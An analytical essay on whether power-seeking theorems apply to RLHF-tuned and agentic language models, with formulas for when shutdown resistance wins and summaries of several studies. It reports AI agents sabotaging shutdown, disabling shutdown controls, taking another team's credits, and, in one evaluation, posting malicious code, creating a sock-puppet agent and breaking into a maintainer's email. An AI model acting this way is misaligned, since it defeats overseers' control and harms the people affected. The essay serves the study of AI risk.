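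Turner and Tadepalli proved their result for agents whose probability of choosing an outcome rises exponentially with its utility, which resembles the formula for RLHF-tuned models. But their agents have no reference model, or equivalently have one that treats all outcomes alike. A reference model that favors some outcomes over others breaks the symmetry their proof relies on.

The theorems can be made to cover a tuned model by folding the reference model into the goal. If we define a new reward r + β log π0, the tuned model is exactly the kind of agent that Turner and Tadepalli cover, and the theorem holds for all permutations of the new reward. This redefinition has a basis in practice, since Rafailov and colleagues write the reward used in practice in nearly this form. But permuting the new reward also permutes the reference model. The theorem then counts starting models that accept shutdown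 98% of the time equally with ones that accept it 1% of the time, although developers don't pick their pretrained models from such a set.

For one form of resistance to become more likely than acceptance, its reward must be higher by more than β times the logarithm of the ratio of acceptance's starting probability to its own. In the example the ratio is 98, so the gap must exceed about 4.6β, or 0.46 at β = 0.1. If that form of resistance started a thousand times rarer, at one in 100,000, the required gap at the same β would rise only to about 1.15. Because logarithms grow slowly, making a behaviour very rare before RLHF is a weaker defence than it looks if the reward strongly favours that behaviour.

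Real training also may not reach this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls such limiting results only suggestive, and notes that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the model has moved a set distance. Stopping early also offers protection, since in the example acceptance can't fall below one half until the divergence on that prompt reaches about 1.27. But a limit on the average divergence over all prompts offers less protection, because if shutdown requests are rare in the training data, the model could change a great deal on them and hardly move the average.

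### A reward for every policy

One objection is that how the model was trained may not matter, because whatever it does is optimal for some reward, and the theorems are about optimal policies for rewards.

Any language model is optimal for some reward in the token-level MDP, provided that optimality takes into account a penalty for departing from a reference model. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary and exponentiates these numbers to get probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues show that the logits can be read as the total future reward each token leads to under a policy that is optimal given this penalty. A reward function that makes the logits correct can then be recovered from them, though they warn that it may not be smooth or well behaved.

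The result is useful because it shows that direct preference optimization (DPO) implicitly learns a reward for each token, not only for the reply as a whole. DPO is an alternative to RLHF that takes less compute and trains on people's comparisons without a separate scoring network.

Knowing that a model is optimal for some reward doesn't help predict whether it resists shutdown, because this is true of every possible policy. For any behaviour in the shutdown example, we can set each option's reward to β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and the formula returns exactly that behaviour. We can approximate a model that always accepts shutdown, or one that always resists, as closely as we like in this way. Similarly, a robot that only twitches is optimal for a reward function that rewards twitching.

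The theorems compare a reward with its permutations, but a reward inferred from a finished model gives no reason to think that the model could easily have had a permuted one. The inferred reward summarises what the model already does on each piece of text, so one would have to look at the model's behaviour first to learn what it would do if asked to shut down.

### The question under the 2022 paper

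When Turner announced the 2022 paper online, one reader asked how language models, if they end up being useful, get around the theorems. The reader also wondered whether one could prove something about RLHF with two components, one that rewards capability and one that discourages seeking power, and suggested that the first might outweigh the second.

Another reader answered that this kind of failure would probably be easy to produce, but need not stop language models from being useful. The reader relied on "goal agnosticism", the idea that a pretrained model has no preferences of its own about the world, whatever its characters may want. Such models are very good at picking up conditions from their input and applying them, so developers can add what they want piece by piece, including concern about how a goal is achieved, which a simple goal leaves out. A later *FAQ* on the subject presents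 this as a way to get very capable AI without first pointing a strong optimiser at human values. The reader still thought that any simple statement of values is safe to optimise only within limits, and that nothing guarantees people will use language models within safe limits.

This seems a reasonable account of why pretraining alone doesn't trigger the theorems, but it doesn't answer the question about two components. The RLHF formula gives at least a partial answer. Let g be the extra task reward that the model gets by resisting shutdown, and let c be the amount that raters take off for resisting. With the starting probabilities used above, that form of resistance becomes likelier than acceptance when

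g > c + β × ln 98

In ordinary chat, g should be close to zero. The episode ends once the reply is scored, so being switched off afterwards does not lower the model's reward in training. The capability component can then win only if c is negative, meaning that raters prefer replies that resist.

Preference tuning might not always push in the safe direction, though. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the same 76 prompts. The prompts try to draw out reasoning about things like evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour, and another language model judged the answers. After supervised tuning on example answers, 25.0% of the replies showed such reasoning. After DPO, the figure was 38.2%. (It then rose further before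 a later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers brought it down to 11.8%.)

After DPO, the model began to show such reasoning on 18 prompts and stopped on 8, which accounts for the rise. A sign test on those 26 changes gives a p-value of about 0.08, so chance could explain the difference. A second judge agreed with the first on only about 69% of replies, averaged over all versions of the model. The prompts also measure what the model writes about shutdown, which may differ from what it would do.

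The starting figure may be more useful. Before any preference tuning, a quarter of the replies already contained the reasoning in question, though the prompts were leading. If the reference model in the shutdown example resisted 25% of the time, split evenly between the two ways, a reward of 1 for only one of them would make resistance more likely than not at any β below about 0.6, up from the example's original threshold of 0.22.

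## What tools and reinforcement learning change, 2023 to 2026

By late 2026 the leading language models work as agents on long tasks, and "pretraining plus light RLHF" no longer describes how developers make them. Scaffolding, the software that runs a model in a loop with tools, memory and a task, gives the model an environment outside its own text. Agentic reinforcement learning trains the model on many-step tasks that it carries out with those tools, so the training selects for behavior that gets results. Turner had allowed for both developments. In the memo where he called his own counting arguments irrelevant, he listed first among his real worries that people would turn models into agents with scaffolding and then give them large projects.

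### An environment with something to lose

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes how language model agents usually work. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model writes a plan, software carries it out, and the results go back to the model so that it can revise the plan.

For a chatbot whose world is the text so far, nothing that happens outside affects what it can type next. But when an agent works at a computer terminal, its files persist, its accounts can hold money or computing credits, and someone can kill the process it runs in. Killing the process cuts the agent off from every outcome it could have reached by continuing to run. Scaffolding therefore restores, at least roughly, the assumption that an agent can reach more outcomes by surviving than by being shut down. The exact mathematics may not carry over.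 Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply their result to problems with infinitely many states that the agent only partly observes, and an agent at a terminal sees little beyond the output of its own commands.

Scaffolding doesn't change the network's weights, so it can't change what training selected for. It does turn the prompt into something like a goal. In the Pac-Man example, a prompt could already retarget the model, and with tools, the model can respond to a similar prompt by moving real files and money. But people ask for particular things and set limits, and the model may follow the limits as readily as the task.

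### Selection for results

In agentic reinforcement learning, a grader scores the result of the whole task. This may make the model more retargetable, as Turner and Tadepalli expected of better training algorithms in general. In their example, the only reward in Montezuma's Revenge is for staying at the opening position, and any reasonable algorithm learns to stay there. If the reward is moved to the end of the game, only an algorithm strong enough to finish the game will find it and learn to pursue it.

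They explained in the same way why the agents of 2022 were harmless. Those agents did not resist shutdown because they could not learn such complicated sequences of actions, and greater skill would remove that protection. They admit that the step from there to power-seeking is speculative, because it assumes that different reward settings would train different internal goals. Even an algorithm that developers could train toward almost any goal may end up with a harmless one if they direct the training well.

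Long tasks also change the RLHF example, in which resisting shutdown is more likely than accepting it when g > c + β × ln 98. Here g is the extra task reward for resisting, c is the penalty for resisting, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. In ordinary chat, g was about zero. Suppose instead that an agent gets 1 for finishing a long task and 0 for leaving it unfinished, and that a shutdown request arrives halfway. If the agent can work around the request and finish, g is 1. With the same invented starting probabilities, accepting shutdown remains more likely only if c is above 0.54 at β = 0.1, or above 0.95 at β = 0.01. With a smaller β, the result depends more on graders noticing the workaround and penalizing it.

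This calculation applies only if some training episodes include a shutdown request that interferes with the task. Otherwise, the reward neither favours nor discourages resistance, and the agent's response to a later request depends on how it generalises.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which is about all the goals compatible with an agent's training, covers that case. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Both "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

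The proof compares a shutdown state, which gives its reward once, with a state the agent can revisit. Let V be the agent's expected discounted number of visits to the second state. If shutdown is the best choice under some goal, its reward must be at least V times the other state's reward. Swapping the two rewards makes the revisitable state worth V times the larger reward, so shutdown is no longer best whenever V is above 1.

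If the agent first reaches a state at step k and can then stay there, V is γ^(k−1)/(1−γ). This is above 1 for states up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9 and up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. Agents with longer horizons therefore have more states to swap with, and the guaranteed share of compatible goals that avoid shutdown rises.

Some of the premises are harder to meet than they look. Rewards can't be negative, which excludes an agent that is penalized for every step it takes before stopping. The agent must also be unable to return to any state it saw in training. The token-level MDP meets this premise because the text only grows, so a text that wasn't seen in training can't turn into one that was. But no state can recur while the text is growing, so the guaranteed share is zero. If the states are instead conditions of the computer, they can recur, but the agent can probably also return to conditions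 it saw in training, such as an idle terminal. Some description in between might meet both premises, though Krakovna and Kramar leave it to future work to determine how likely their assumptions are to hold.

The objection to counting applies to a different premise, that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible ones. CoinRun is a good reason to doubt that premise. Formally, the compatible goals include every way of assigning rewards to the unseen levels, and most of these would send the agent to arbitrary places, but the real agent did something simple. The example does support the weaker claim that good behaviour in training can leave the goal undetermined.

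### Power without a Markov decision process

In Tarsney's account, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and it maximises expected utility over those outcomes. The account does not require an MDP, discounting or a reward at each step. It fits a long task with one judgment at the end well. The agent's options at any point are a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and the agent has more power when it has a wider range of options.

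A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, or probability distribution over outcomes. With some idealisation, a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it could also choose others. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated utilities is then more likely than not to choose survival. If the surviving agent could also shift the odds in that lottery slightly in any direction, it chooses survival with probability 1, because it can always move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

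The same paper proves a limit on such predictions. Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, with four possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent's utilities | Can rule one outcome out | Can make one outcome likelier |
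|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other three | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers to make the one good outcome more likely. So no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and also predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know. The prediction is better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because nearly every goal benefits from that. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little about agents in a crowded world where nobody can get such power. A coding agent with a budget and a supervisor seems to be in that position.

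Tarsney's account drops the MDP but assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. This is a stronger assumption than retargetability, and nobody has shown that it holds for a language-model agent. The objection to counting also still applies in full. "Randomly generated" here means, among other things, that any assignment of utilities is exactly as likely as any of its permutations. Tarsney justifies this as a way to express ignorance about an agent's goals, and says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems are anything close to random. Developers know a good deal about what they trained a model to do. They have real doubts about whether the training worked, but they don't consider every other possible aim as likely as writing the requested software.

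### Written answers over the course of training

Experiments can at least check whether reinforcement learning moves models in the direction the theorems suggest. Yufei He and colleagues asked this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), which introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts. Alparslan and colleagues later gave these prompts to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think: one after supervised tuning, one after DPO, 13 during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the final release. GPT-4o scored every answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored them again as a check.

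| Version | Instrumental answers | Agreement between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| DPO | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 65.8% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final release | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The rise to 46.1% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning increases instrumental answers. The number of instrumental answers rose by 16 between supervised tuning and step 200, but 10 of those came with DPO, before this reinforcement learning began. Step 200 also gave the highest of many readings, with much lower ones on either side, and the two judges agreed on little more than half of its answers.

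The later fall is more convincing. From supervised tuning to the final release, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 prompts and started on 3. The p-values for the two significance tests are 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in the main text, an unexplained discrepancy that doesn't change the conclusion. The rate of instrumental answers also fell in the 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only its two end points.

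This is evidence against the idea that any kind of reinforcement learning leads models to talk about power. It is much weaker evidence about agents that act through tools. A model is rewarded for a correct answer to a maths problem whether or not it survives or acquires anything, so g is again about zero. Alparslan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Their test also limited replies to 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned at greater length and ran out of room, that could account for some of the fall.

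### Agents with a shortcut in reach

In a 2025 test by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, models working on simple maths problems sabotaged their own shutdown at high rates. Rajamanoharan and Nanda re-examined the behaviour and found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of it. When a model is instructed both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, with no stated priority, it may keep working because it misreads the instructions rather than to preserve itself.

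Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed the experiment in *Instrumental Choices* with this problem in mind. They tested ten models on seven office-style tasks in simulated computer systems, such as keeping a cloud service within budget or submitting an analysis before a machine goes out of service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentioned, such as taking credits from another team or disabling the shutdown controls. Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. After each run, a program checked the state of the system rather than relying on what the model said.

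The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The reported differences between conditions give these counts:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague rules | 14 |
| Critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
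| Official route blocked | 37 |

When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, the models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, about 2%. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, and the models almost never took a permitted shortcut once it was made useless. So their choices respond to what an action achieves, as we would expect from instrumental reasoning but not from mere confusion about the rules.

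However, the models are far from optimal for completing the task. A policy optimal for completion alone would take the shortcut whenever it could if the official route was blocked, but the models took it in only 37 of 210 runs. Lack of skill may explain some of the other runs, but not all. For example, when one service was still 500 credits short after safe measures, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

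The differences between models are hard to reconcile with a forecast based on most possible goals. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none in 168 runs each. Small changes to the instructions also affected the results. In a follow-up on the three worst tasks, the Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, and in 4 of 18 when they were also reminded of the policy.

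Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. The agent usually tried the official route first and took the shortcut only when that failed. This looks like pursuit of the task in the prompt, which doesn't require the model to have a lasting goal of its own. However, the tasks were short, and models may have recognised some of them as tests without their output mentioning it.

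### Amodei and Christiano in 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticised the theoretical argument for power-seeking in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that they assume a model "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In his view, models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from pretraining. He still considers power-seeking a real risk, based on a more moderate version of the argument.

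One critic answered that today's models show little power-seeking because they are still weak. The critic added that if a developer built a powerful system without the tendency, someone else could build a stronger one with it. A defender of Amodei replied that a programming agent might understand that taking over the world would help it finish its program and still just write the code, because training had shaped it to write code, not to maximise the chance that the code exists. The runs in which models left a blocked task unfinished fit the defender's account. But training that rewards only the finished result does less to keep a model behaving that way, so the critic's point about competition between developers is hard to dismiss.

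Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is more worried. As Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, he told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By Field's account, he and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton see RLHF as a temporary fix, because it gives models an incentive to score well but does not teach them to help people. This argument is based on what training rewards and does not require counting possible goals.

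Christiano's example was a Claude agent in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete its assigned challenge, the agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in the way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and also broke into the maintainer's email. One case can't show how often this happens, and the agent was again pursuing its assigned task. But it carried out the kind of long, complicated sequence of actions that Turner and Tadepalli thought the agents of 2022 could not learn.

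Later that month, Christiano said in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models. He gave no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.
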